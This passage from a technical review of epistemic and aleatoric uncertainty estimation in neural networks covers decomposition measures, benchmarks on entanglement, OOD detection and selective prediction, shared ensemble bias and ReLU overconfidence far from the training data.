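| Pairwise divergence | $\mathbb{E}_{m,m'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_m \parallel p_{m'})$ | 0.72 | infinite |
| Reverse mutual information | $\mathbb{E}_m\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \parallel p_m)$ | 0.44 | infinite |
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}_m\,(p_m - \bar p)^2$ | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Width of the credal set | $\max p - \min p$ | 1 | 1 |

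None of them gives complete ignorance a higher value than the choice between two extreme coins.

**Pairwise divergence** compares every member with every other member instead of with the average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) argues for it on the grounds that the averaged prediction may not match the true probabilities. In the two-headed-or-two-tailed case, the average is 0.5, which the learner knows is false. Pairwise divergence is the expected regret of someone who uses one member picked at random when another, also picked at random, is right, so it is a sensible measure for people who deploy a single network. On input C of the five-member example, this regret is 1.272 nats, compared with 0.478 for someone who uses the average. Pairwise divergence is never lower than mutual information. When the members are close together, as on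 input D, it is about twice as high, so the two measures then rank inputs almost identically.

The same researchers later placed this measure in a larger family in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024). The measures differ in which model makes the prediction and which model stands in for the unknown truth. Each can be one particular network, the average of all members, or a member picked at random, which gives nine measures. Mutual information uses a random member for the prediction and the average for the truth. If the average is used for both, epistemic uncertainty is always zero. They found that the best measure depended on the task and on how they produced the members.

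Hofman et al. and Kotelevskii et al. replace log loss with a proper score that users choose to match the loss they will incur. A single score can also produce several measures, depending on what replaces the unknown truth. Alamri et al. object that listing all the combinations doesn't show which one suits a given situation.

**Credal sets.** A credal set is a set of probabilities that the learner considers possible, with no weights attached. It can distinguish complete ignorance from knowledge of the odds, because the set for complete ignorance runs from 0 to 1, while the set for a coin known to be fair contains only 0.5. For two classes, the width of the set is a simple measure of epistemic uncertainty. The width is largest for complete ignorance and doesn't change when the whole set shifts up or down. But it depends only on the most extreme members, so one badly trained network can determine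 the result. The width also can't distinguish complete ignorance from knowing that the probability is either 0 or 1, as the last row of the table shows. Wimmer and colleagues note that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty isn't necessarily easier with such representations.

**Subjective risk.** Alamri and colleagues offer an explanation of the existing measures instead of a new one. The usual test of a model draws a label from the true probabilities and scores the model's forecast. They reverse the roles, drawing a label from a random member and scoring the true probabilities as if they were the forecast. With log loss, the expected score is

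$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where $p^*$ is the truth. Other losses give other measures in the same positions.

The reversal greatly changes the term for disagreement between members. If the truth is fixed and the roles stay as usual, that term measures the members' spread around a normalised geometric mean, and on input C it is 0.788 nats instead of 0.478. Alamri and colleagues defend the reversed version because it heavily penalises a model for predicting outcomes that are nearly impossible in reality. That is reasonable to measure, but forecasters are ordinarily scored with a different loss.

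Unlike the regret identity, their formula holds even if the posterior is wrong, because the bias term accounts for the members' shared error. On input A, if the true probability is 0.5, the bias is 0.495 nats, even though the mutual information is zero. Nobody can calculate the bias from the members' predictions alone, because it also depends on the true probabilities.

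## How can estimates of epistemic uncertainty be checked, and what do the checks show?

A label records which class occurred but not how likely it was, so it can't show how much of a network's loss is regret, meaning loss beyond what a perfect predictor would have had. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 and the label is 1, for an NLL of 0.357. If the true probability was 1, a perfect predictor would have lost nothing, so the whole loss is regret. If the true probability was 0.7, the forecast was perfect and the regret is zero.

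More test inputs don't solve the problem, because each input has its own true probability and usually only one label. Single labels are enough to check calibration, but a calibrated network can still have a large regret on every input. This happens in the earlier example, where 100 scans all get a forecast of 0.59 although their labels are deterministic.

Most checks are therefore indirect. Some test whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates change independently, and others test whether the epistemic estimate helps with a practical task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. More recently, researchers have used data whose true probabilities they know or can estimate closely.

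### Do the two estimates change independently?

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) first tested uncertainty estimates on a curve whose noise they controlled, in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They drew 1,000 training points from $x \sin x$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, with noise that grows with $x$, and had the models predict up to $x = 15$. Beyond $x = 10$, the true noise keeps growing, but the aleatoric estimate from an ensemble of five networks stayed constant. Monte Carlo dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty inside the training range.

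Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also used photographs of faces that ten people had each labelled with one of eight emotions. On the five images that people disagreed about most, the aleatoric estimates usually resembled the spread of the human labels. The epistemic estimates differed much more between methods, even though the methods used the same underlying network. Flipout, a form of variational inference, gave zero epistemic uncertainty on all five images. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attribute this to the way Flipout reduces variance during training. They had also switched off its prior, which seems a more likely cause because it left nothing in the loss to keep the weights spread out.

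In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information across the test images. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Images with high expected entropy therefore tend to have high mutual information too. They conclude that none of the methods separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice.

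In one ImageNet study, the researchers accepted that some correlation between estimates of ambiguity and of epistemic uncertainty is inevitable, because the dataset contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks also know less about the ambiguous ones. To estimate how much, they correlated the disagreement between human annotators with the networks' epistemic uncertainty under a related decomposition, and got at most 0.45. That figure may be too low. The annotator data contain tied values, so no estimate can match their order perfectly. Even the estimates tested as predictors of human disagreement mostly reached only 0.37 to 0.46, and none scored much higher.

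### When noise and ignorance really do go together

A high correlation between the estimates is a failure only if the true quantities are less correlated. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 on three images:

| True probability of class 1 | Noise (entropy) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.144 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 1.175 |

The network is overconfident, which reduces its performance most on the ambiguous image. Perfect estimates of noise and regret would have a rank correlation of 1 here.

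Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Mucsányi's test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* and support it with data. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Treating the shares of those labels as the true probabilities, they calculated the noise and the regret for each image. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so much of the 0.93 correlation that Mucsányi and his co-authors found on the same kind of images could be accurate. The networks were different, so the figures can't simply be subtracted. On a group of eight other image datasets, the correlation was at most 0.62.

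de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, agree with the objection and propose a different test. They compare a clear photograph of an unfamiliar object with one in which something blocks the object from view. Asking a person could help with the first, while the second needs a new photograph. For the estimates to guide that choice, each has to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and ignore the other kind, which they call orthogonality. Consistency alone isn't enough. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would be consistent, because total uncertainty rises with noise and with ignorance.

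To test this, they changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They retrained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and on data with up to 100% of the labels shuffled, which should change mainly the aleatoric one. In each experiment they correlated the average estimates with the network's error. Writing $a$ and $e$ for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, their score is

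$$\frac{1}{4}\Big( |\rho_{\text{noise}}(a) - 1| + |\rho_{\text{data}}(e) - 1| + |\rho_{\text{data}}(a)| + |\rho_{\text{noise}}(e)| \Big)$$

where $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ is the correlation in the experiment with shuffled labels and $\rho_{\text{data}}$ the one in the experiment with different amounts of data. Zero is perfect. Reporting total uncertainty twice would score about 0.5, since the first two terms would be near zero and the last two near one.

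Averaged over four datasets, the split into expected entropy and mutual information scored 0.434 with ensembles, 0.460 with dropout and 0.363 with Flipout, which had a prior this time. Lower is better, so all three averages are better than 0.5, though not by much. The older approach based on the variance of the logits, which goes back to Kendall and Gal, scored between 0.507 and 0.729.

An ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet did better, at 0.248. Its mutual information, the epistemic estimate, had a correlation of 0.974 with error when the amount of data changed and 0.015 when the label noise changed, which is close to ideal. Expected entropy, the aleatoric estimate, followed the label noise almost perfectly but failed the check because it had a correlation of 0.947 when the amount of data changed, where it should have stayed level.

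The direction of that failure can depend on how long the networks train. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose as de Jong and colleagues added data, but it fell in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller datasets to prevent underfitting. That probably gave the networks time to memorise the few examples and become confident, which lowers expected entropy.

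De Jong and colleagues' score correlates averages across a few training runs, so a very small change can ruin it. An aleatoric estimate that fell in a straight line from 0.100 to 0.094 as accuracy rose would count as a complete failure, even though hardly anyone would notice the change. They also acknowledge that a good score for a whole dataset doesn't guarantee correct estimates for individual inputs.

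### Adding label noise on purpose

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured the size of the change as well. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in expected entropy. A ratio of 0 means that the added noise left the epistemic estimate alone, and 1 means that both estimates changed by the same percentage. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. These are the absolute ratios for mutual information:

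| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, pretrained network frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

The first two columns are for a Bayesian network trained from start to finish with variational inference. The last is for a network already trained on other images, with its weights kept fixed and only a Bayesian layer trained on top. Mutual information hardly changed with label noise in the network trained from start to finish, but changed strongly in the other. A small ratio can still correspond to a noticeable change in mutual information, because a ratio of 0.02 allows an 18% change if expected entropy rises tenfold. But that can't explain a gap as large as the one between the last two columns.

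De Jong and colleagues found something similar with an ensemble whose members started from the same pretrained weights. Each of its estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was meant to exclude. The ensemble's score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch.

Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations reported by Mucsányi and colleagues come as much from using pretrained networks as from the formula. This can't be the full explanation because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues say the networks were trained from scratch. The tests also measure different things. The label-noise test measures how adding noise changes the average estimate over a whole test set, while Mucsányi's test compares images within one test set, where ambiguous images may also have the highest epistemic uncertainty.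 A method can therefore do well on the label-noise test and still give highly correlated estimates on Mucsányi's.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most common practical test is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that come from a different source. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher epistemic uncertainty estimate than a random input that resembles the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

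Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call Dirty-MNIST the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks. It combines ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that each resemble two digits, and networks train on both. The OOD test images are clothes from Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary digits should have low expected entropy and low mutual information. Ambiguous digits should have high expected entropy and low mutual information, and clothes should have the reverse. Borras and colleagues found that these groups stayed separate when they stored a Bayesian network's weights with as few as 4 bits, which took as little as an eighth of the memory.

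The pattern required for clothes, high mutual information with low expected entropy, is strange. A picture of a shoe has no true probability of being a 3 or a 7, so there is no regret to estimate. The pattern means that the members confidently pick different digits. It would be more sensible for every member to give each digit a probability of 10%, but that response would fail the benchmark because it has zero mutual information and the highest possible expected entropy.

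Paplhám and colleagues explain more generally why OOD detection is a different task from estimating regret. The best possible score for it is

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ood}}$ and $p_{\text{id}}$ are the densities of the input $x$ in the unfamiliar source and in the training source. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most OOD inputs for any given rate of false alarms. Neither the labels nor the network's predictions appear in this formula. Two networks with very different regrets would therefore have the same ideal OOD score. More training data would reduce a network's regret on familiar inputs, but the ratio would stay where it was.

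The out-of-distribution (OOD) results of Mucsányi and colleagues fit this account. They mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted copies, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, was best at detecting the corrupted copies. It was also the only method whose training used the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were slightly stronger. DDU, which has a similar design, came last with an AUC of 0.675. For methods that produce several predictions, measures of disagreement among those predictions were often not the best detectors.

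The Mahalanobis score had no correlation with human disagreement about the images, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs of specialised scores a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. However, a low correlation is not enough to show that a pair does this, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with any score. There must also be evidence that each score measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

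### Choosing labels and refusing predictions

Active learning is another common test, and it too has its own ideal score. The most useful input to label is the one that most reduces the network's loss on all future inputs. For a single new label, Paplhám and colleagues write its value as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\, r(x', D) - r\big(x', D \cup \{(x, y)\}\big) \Big]$$

Here $r(x', D)$ is the regret on a future input $x'$ of a network trained on data $D$, and the second term is the regret on $x'$ after adding $x$ and its label $y$ to $D$ and retraining. A scan that looks like no other patient's might have a very high regret, but labelling it would hardly improve predictions for other patients. Mutual information is the ideal score when the goal is instead to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label.

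Paplhám and colleagues ran active learning using the true regret, which a perfect epistemic estimator would provide, on datasets with repeated labels for every training image. On DCIC, a group of image datasets including plankton, tree species and microscopy, choosing which images to label by true regret was slightly worse than choosing at random. The median difference in accuracy over the learning process was −0.2% when the networks trained on the full spread of human labels and −4.0% when they trained on one label per image. On APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs labeled with people's guesses of age, true regret beat random choice by 2.8% and 7.5% respectively. On both, scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better than the true regret. A method that does badly at active learning may therefore still estimate its own regret very well.

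Selective prediction, in which a system rejects the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, is a better test. The ideal uncertainty score depends on the reason for rejecting inputs. If the aim is to minimize errors among the accepted predictions, the system should reject the inputs with the highest expected loss, which is noise plus regret. If rejected inputs go to someone better informed, the system should rank inputs by regret alone, because that person can't predict the noise either.

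Suppose a network correctly gives one input a probability of 0.55, but gives another 0.7 when the true probability is 0.95. The expected loss is 0.688 on the first input, all of it due to noise. On the second it is 0.399, of which 0.200 is regret, the extra loss from predicting the wrong probability. A system that can refuse only one input should refuse the first to avoid losses, or the second if it has an expert to ask.

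Many systems want some of both. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a system has to keep both its average loss and its average regret within set limits, the best score is a weighted sum,

$$(1 - \lambda) \times \text{noise} + \lambda \times \text{regret}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the order is the same as for total expected loss, and at 1 only the regret counts. In the example, the second input becomes the one to refuse once $\lambda$ is above 0.71. A method with accurate separate estimates could serve any of these systems by changing a single weight, which is a good practical reason to want them.

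### Fourteen methods ranked by different tasks

The ideal scores differ, but the same methods could still win at every task if they were simply better all round. Paplhám and colleagues checked this with fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. To score a method on regret, they refused inputs in order of its epistemic estimate and measured the average regret of the rest, for every possible share of refusals. They rescaled the result so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random order scores 1, which prevents a more accurate network from winning just because its regret is lower everywhere. Then they ranked the fourteen methods on each task and computed the rank correlations between those rankings:

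| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and OOD detection (near / far) | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

"Near" OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a network trained on CIFAR-10, are relatively similar to the training data. The DCIC medians leave out three of the eight datasets because the regret rankings on those three changed too much between seeds.

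On CIFAR-10H, a method's performance at OOD detection or active learning is almost no help in predicting how well it identifies regret. The correlations are imprecise, because with only fourteen methods a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.65. They also depend on the loss. With the Brier score and zero-one loss instead of NLL, the correlation with OOD detection on CIFAR-10H was between 0.22 and 0.53. But the correlations with active learning were low on nearly every dataset, and the regret rankings were mostly stable, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the disagreement. It is reasonable to stop treating success at OOD detection or active learning as proof of a good epistemic estimate.

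The high agreement with selective prediction offers limited reassurance. On CIFAR-10H, 69% of the networks' expected loss was regret, and ranking the images by total loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by regret (correlation 0.99), so a score that is good for one task has to be good for the other. When networks trained on the full spread of human labels, more of their remaining loss was noise. On DCIC, the median share of regret fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between regret and total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. With this training, the two tasks ranked the methods almost independently on one of the tree datasets (correlation 0.25), even though the regret ranking was stable between seeds (0.82).

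### Do separate estimates help?

If separate estimates are useful, a weighted sum of the two estimates should beat either one alone when a system has to limit both loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues measure this with the Pareto gap. They use the true noise and regret to calculate the best achievable combinations of loss, regret and share of accepted inputs. The gap is how far a method's best combinations fall short of these on average, scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is the result of ordering inputs at random.

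On most of the datasets, one true score was nearly optimal for every trade-off, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether separate estimates help. On two DCIC datasets, one with images of pigs and the other with images of trees, total expected loss and regret ranked the images in clearly different orders. The best weighted sum had a gap only 4% and 9% smaller than the better single estimate on these two datasets, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. Separate estimates added little even though the weights and thresholds were chosen on the test set itself, which favored the weighted sum.

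Treating human labels as the truth has limits. With fifty labels per image, the standard error of a class's share can reach 0.07. This sampling error adds an average of about 0.01 nats to the measured regret of an image that could be either of two classes, and nothing to that of an image that everyone is certain to agree about. That would slightly raise the correlation between noise and regret, and it could affect the ranks of easy images, whose regrets are tiny. The shares also describe what people would call a small, blurry photograph, which can differ from what was in front of the camera.

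Paplhám and colleagues also note that their regret covers the whole gap between a network and the ideal predictor, including errors from an unsuitable architecture or poor training, so it doesn't measure how much of that gap more data would close. Another limit is that they used one architecture per dataset and only three seeds (five on APPA-REAL). They conclude that researchers should specify the decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support, and they call for more datasets with repeated labels on which loss and regret differ.

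Toure and Stephens give a medical example of how much the decision matters. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy and wanted it to refer doubtful cases to a doctor while missing as few serious cases as possible. Mutual information doesn't show which classes the members disagree about, but the earlier variance approximation of it is a sum with one term per class, so they scored each case by the largest term among the serious grades. When the network kept the 80% of cases with the lowest scores, it classified 30.2% of the serious ones among them as safe, compared with 33.9% using ordinary mutual information and 40.1% using predictive entropy. The advantage depended on how they produced the members. With variational inference, the per-class score lowered the rate of missed cases, averaged over all shares of referrals, from 0.436 to 0.285. With dropout, the average was 0.419, against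 0.425 for mutual information.

### Building data with a known answer

Researchers can also create the outcomes artificially. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs from 13 real data tables, such as the chemical measurements of wines, and replaced the outcomes with values from a random function plus noise. Because they know how they drew the function, they can compute the correct posterior, which is how plausible each possible function is given the training sample. The methods under test don't have access to this posterior.

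The experiments combined the 13 tables with three ways of drawing the function (smooth curves from Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian networks), four types of noise and two patterns of training data. This made 312 tasks, each repeated with ten seeds.

Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss that the network's prediction should be expected to have, averaged over all the functions that are still plausible. With squared error it has two parts:

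$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big]}_{\text{posterior spread}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

The variance and the mean are over the plausible functions $f$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the network's prediction. Suppose the plausible distances to a car have a mean of 24 metres and a standard deviation of 2, and the network predicts 27. The posterior spread is 4 and the deployment gap is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 13 square metres. The spread comes from having too little data, and the gap comes from the network making worse use of that data than it could have. Under NLL, as shown earlier, a forecast's expected regret splits the same way, into the mutual information plus the forecast's divergence from the average.

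This definition differs from the regret that Paplhám and colleagues measured, which compares the prediction with the one true answer. If the car happens to be exactly 27 metres away, the regret is zero, but only by luck, because the network could not have learned the exact distance from the data. Wizgall and colleagues argue that a sensible learner should still be uncertain in that case. Regret is the right quantity for measuring how large a network's errors were, but even a perfect estimator would not match the regret of individual inputs, because it could not predict luck.

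### How close the estimates come

Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods by the rank correlation between their uncertainty estimates and the true values. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimates therefore varied from nearly worthless to useful. As a rough guide, if the estimates and true values both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 55% of pairs of inputs are in the right order, and 0.69 would mean about 75%, where guessing gives 50%.

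The two best methods put a Gaussian process either on the inputs or on top of a neural network that is constrained to keep different inputs apart. Evidential networks were among the worst, as Jürgens and colleagues' results would suggest. The ranking of methods was fairly stable across the 13 tables, the types of noise and the three ways of drawing the function. Methods ranked somewhat higher when the true function resembled their assumptions, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three ways.

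Every method's epistemic estimate was closer to the posterior spread alone than to the full epistemic uncertainty. This is expected of measures of disagreement. If all the members in the example predict about 27 metres, their variance is near zero and does not reflect the gap of 9.

With the truth available, Wizgall and colleagues could also correct the entanglement test. They subtract the correlation between the true quantities from the correlation between the estimates, and call the result excess entanglement. These are the figures for six of the methods:

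| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, full epistemic uncertainty | Excess, posterior spread only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Network with Gaussian process layer | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Boosted trees with evidential output | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

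The true noise and the true posterior spread had an average correlation of 0.42. Most of these methods try to estimate the posterior spread, and when measured against it, several have an excess close to zero. The boosted trees in the last row do fail, because their two estimates always rank the inputs identically. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least by this standard. The comparison is loose, since one group studied numerical outcomes in tables and the other studied images with class labels.

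Low excess entanglement also wasn't a sign of the best methods. The ensemble had a smaller excess than the network with a Gaussian process layer, but the ensemble's estimates were further from the truth.

### Red wine and white wine

The same group used wine to test whether OOD detection can replace a direct check. They trained the methods on white wines, then used the epistemic estimates to tell red wines from unseen white wines. The resulting ranking of the methods closely matched the one from the direct comparison with the truth. Kendall's W, which is 1 for two identical rankings and 0.5 for two unrelated ones, was 0.89.

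But red wines are chemically so different that a simple measure of distance from the training data separates them almost perfectly. Wizgall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features, and a reference model gave them higher uncertainty than the white ones. These are the AUCs for some of the methods:

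| Method | All wines | Distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with learned noise | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Network with Gaussian process layer | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Distance from training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The first two methods were the best in the direct comparison, but after matching they did little better than guessing. Ensembles now came first, because their members disagreed more on the red wines. W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, so the new ranking had little or no relation to the direct one. A classifier that had seen both kinds of wine could still tell them apart easily (last row). A researcher could have concluded from the first column that Gaussian processes are the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, and from the second that ensembles are.

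Direct checks can also show which changes improve the estimates. Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight neural methods with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs and helps preserve the distances between them. For the four methods that take their epistemic estimate from a single network's features, the correlation with the true values rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Ordinary regularisation achieved at most half of that gain, so constraining the weights doesn't fully explain the improvement. Spectral normalisation made no difference for ensembles and dropout.

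All of these tasks have numerical outcomes, and the Bayesian networks that generated some of them were small, so the rankings may not carry over to image classifiers. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the estimates, which matters when setting a fixed threshold. Johnson and colleagues check the size by comparing estimated and actual squared error, but this requires many people to have labelled each test image.

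## When do models agree and still get it wrong?

The members of an ensemble usually share their training data, architecture and loss, so they can also make the same mistake. In the earlier car example, the members all predicted about 27 metres when the best estimate was 24. Their variance was close to zero, although their predictions were all about 3 metres too high. Statisticians call this systematic error *bias*, and comparing the members' predictions can't reveal it.

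### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, drew their data from a known curve so that they could measure the bias. The left side of the curve swings up and down about seven times with almost no noise, while the right side is smooth but very noisy. Their reference consists of 200 networks, ten for each of 20 freshly drawn datasets, so it shows how much predictions vary with both the data and the random starting weights. The other methods get a single dataset, as they would in practice. These are some of the results for training sets of 100 and 500 points:

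| Method | Variance, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

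The ensemble's variance, which reflects only differences in random seeds, was 17% of the reference's with 100 points and 31% with 500. Jain and Bates reported figures implying that ensembles recover a larger share, but they worked with images and text and reweighted one dataset instead of drawing new ones.

None of the variances includes the bias. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate, although the bias is in the outcome's units and the epistemic estimate is in squared units. Squaring the ensemble's bias of 0.100 gives 0.010, which is still more than twice its variance of 0.004.

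The bias shows up in the aleatoric estimate instead, because a network trained on Gaussian NLL counts its own errors as noise. The variance it should be expected to learn is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise, $f$ the true curve and $\hat f$ the network's prediction. If the noise in the car example has a variance of 1, a network that is always 3 metres off learns a variance of 10, and the distance looks noisy rather than poorly learned. This happened on the left side of the curve, where the ensemble reported a lot of noise and little ignorance, although the truth was the reverse. More data made the ensemble more confident there even while its predictions were still wrong. Regularisation adds to the problem because it makes the fitted curves smoother, which reduces their variance but increases their bias.

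Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, combining several methods, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The last recommendation doesn't fit their results. They write that all the methods' estimates fall below the reference, but with 500 points the Laplace approximation gave 0.487, about 37 times the reference variance. Checking errors on held-out data is safer, but it is possible only where such data exist.

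### Training data from the wrong place

Sometimes the training data contain no information about how to label an input. Suppose a hospital trains a network only on scans of adults, and nobody knows whether a certain mark indicates disease in children. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, studies a simple version of this problem. A hidden fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin tosses whatever the hidden fact is. In region 1, the label always equals the hidden fact.

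Examples from region 0 leave the odds in region 1 at 50/50, so the correct mutual information stays at 0.693 however many are added, but a single label from region 1 reduces it to zero. If labels in region 1 match the hidden fact only 90% of the time, the mutual information starts at 0.368 and is at most $0.6^k$ after $k$ labels, which is about 0.006 after ten. Young therefore objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, since the definition has to specify where the new data come from.

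An ensemble can miss this uncertainty completely. Some networks train on many simulated problems to output the correct averaged prediction for a new dataset directly. On Young's problem, each learns to predict 50/50 in region 1. The ensemble members then agree, so their mutual information is zero instead of 0.693. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed the same.

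With networks that fit one fixed training set exactly, the starting weights can determine the amount of disagreement. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights only in directions covered by the training inputs, and the rest keep their random starting values. The variance of the members' predictions at a new input $x$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and $Px$ is the part of $x$ perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the training inputs all lie along the first axis and the new input is (1, 2), the variance is $4\alpha^2$. That is 4 with $\alpha = 1$ but 0.04 with $\alpha = 0.1$, although the members know equally little in both cases. The formula matched Young's experiments with a median error of 1.9%.

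Both results describe idealised training. They prove that an ensemble's disagreement can be far from the true uncertainty, but ordinary ensembles may do better than either extreme.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Imagine moving away from the origin in a fixed direction $u$, so that the input is $\alpha u$ with $\alpha$ now measuring the distance. After some point there are no more pieces to cross, and the logit of each class is a straight line:

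$$f_c(\alpha u) = a_c\,\alpha + b_c$$

The class with the steepest line eventually has the highest score, and its lead keeps growing with distance. If two classes have equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.3, the steeper one has a probability of 0.953 at a distance of 10, 0.998 at 20 and practically 1 at 100. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers behave this way in almost every direction. They proposed adding noise images with a low-confidence target to the training data, which helps near the data, but confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows.

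An ensemble doesn't necessarily fix this. Far enough from the training data, each member is almost certain of its prediction, so expected entropy approaches zero and mutual information approaches the entropy of the members' votes. That entropy is 0.673 if five members split three to two, and zero if all five predict the same class, in which case the ensemble is as confident as any single network.

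A distribution over the slopes helps more. Suppose the difference between the slopes is Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3. As the input moves further out, the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the logits grow at the same rate, so the averaged probability levels off at about 0.84. Real images can't go infinitely far in any direction, because pixel values have a fixed range, but nothing in ordinary training makes a ReLU network less confident as inputs become stranger.

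### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

A network can also lose the information that an input is unusual, which is called *feature collapse*. Suppose each training input has two measurements, the second is always near zero, and the class depends only on the first. A network can discard the second measurement without increasing its training loss. The input (3, 50) then has the same internal features as the familiar input (3, 0), so every later layer produces the same output for both. All the members of an ensemble may discard the same measurement and agree on the new input.

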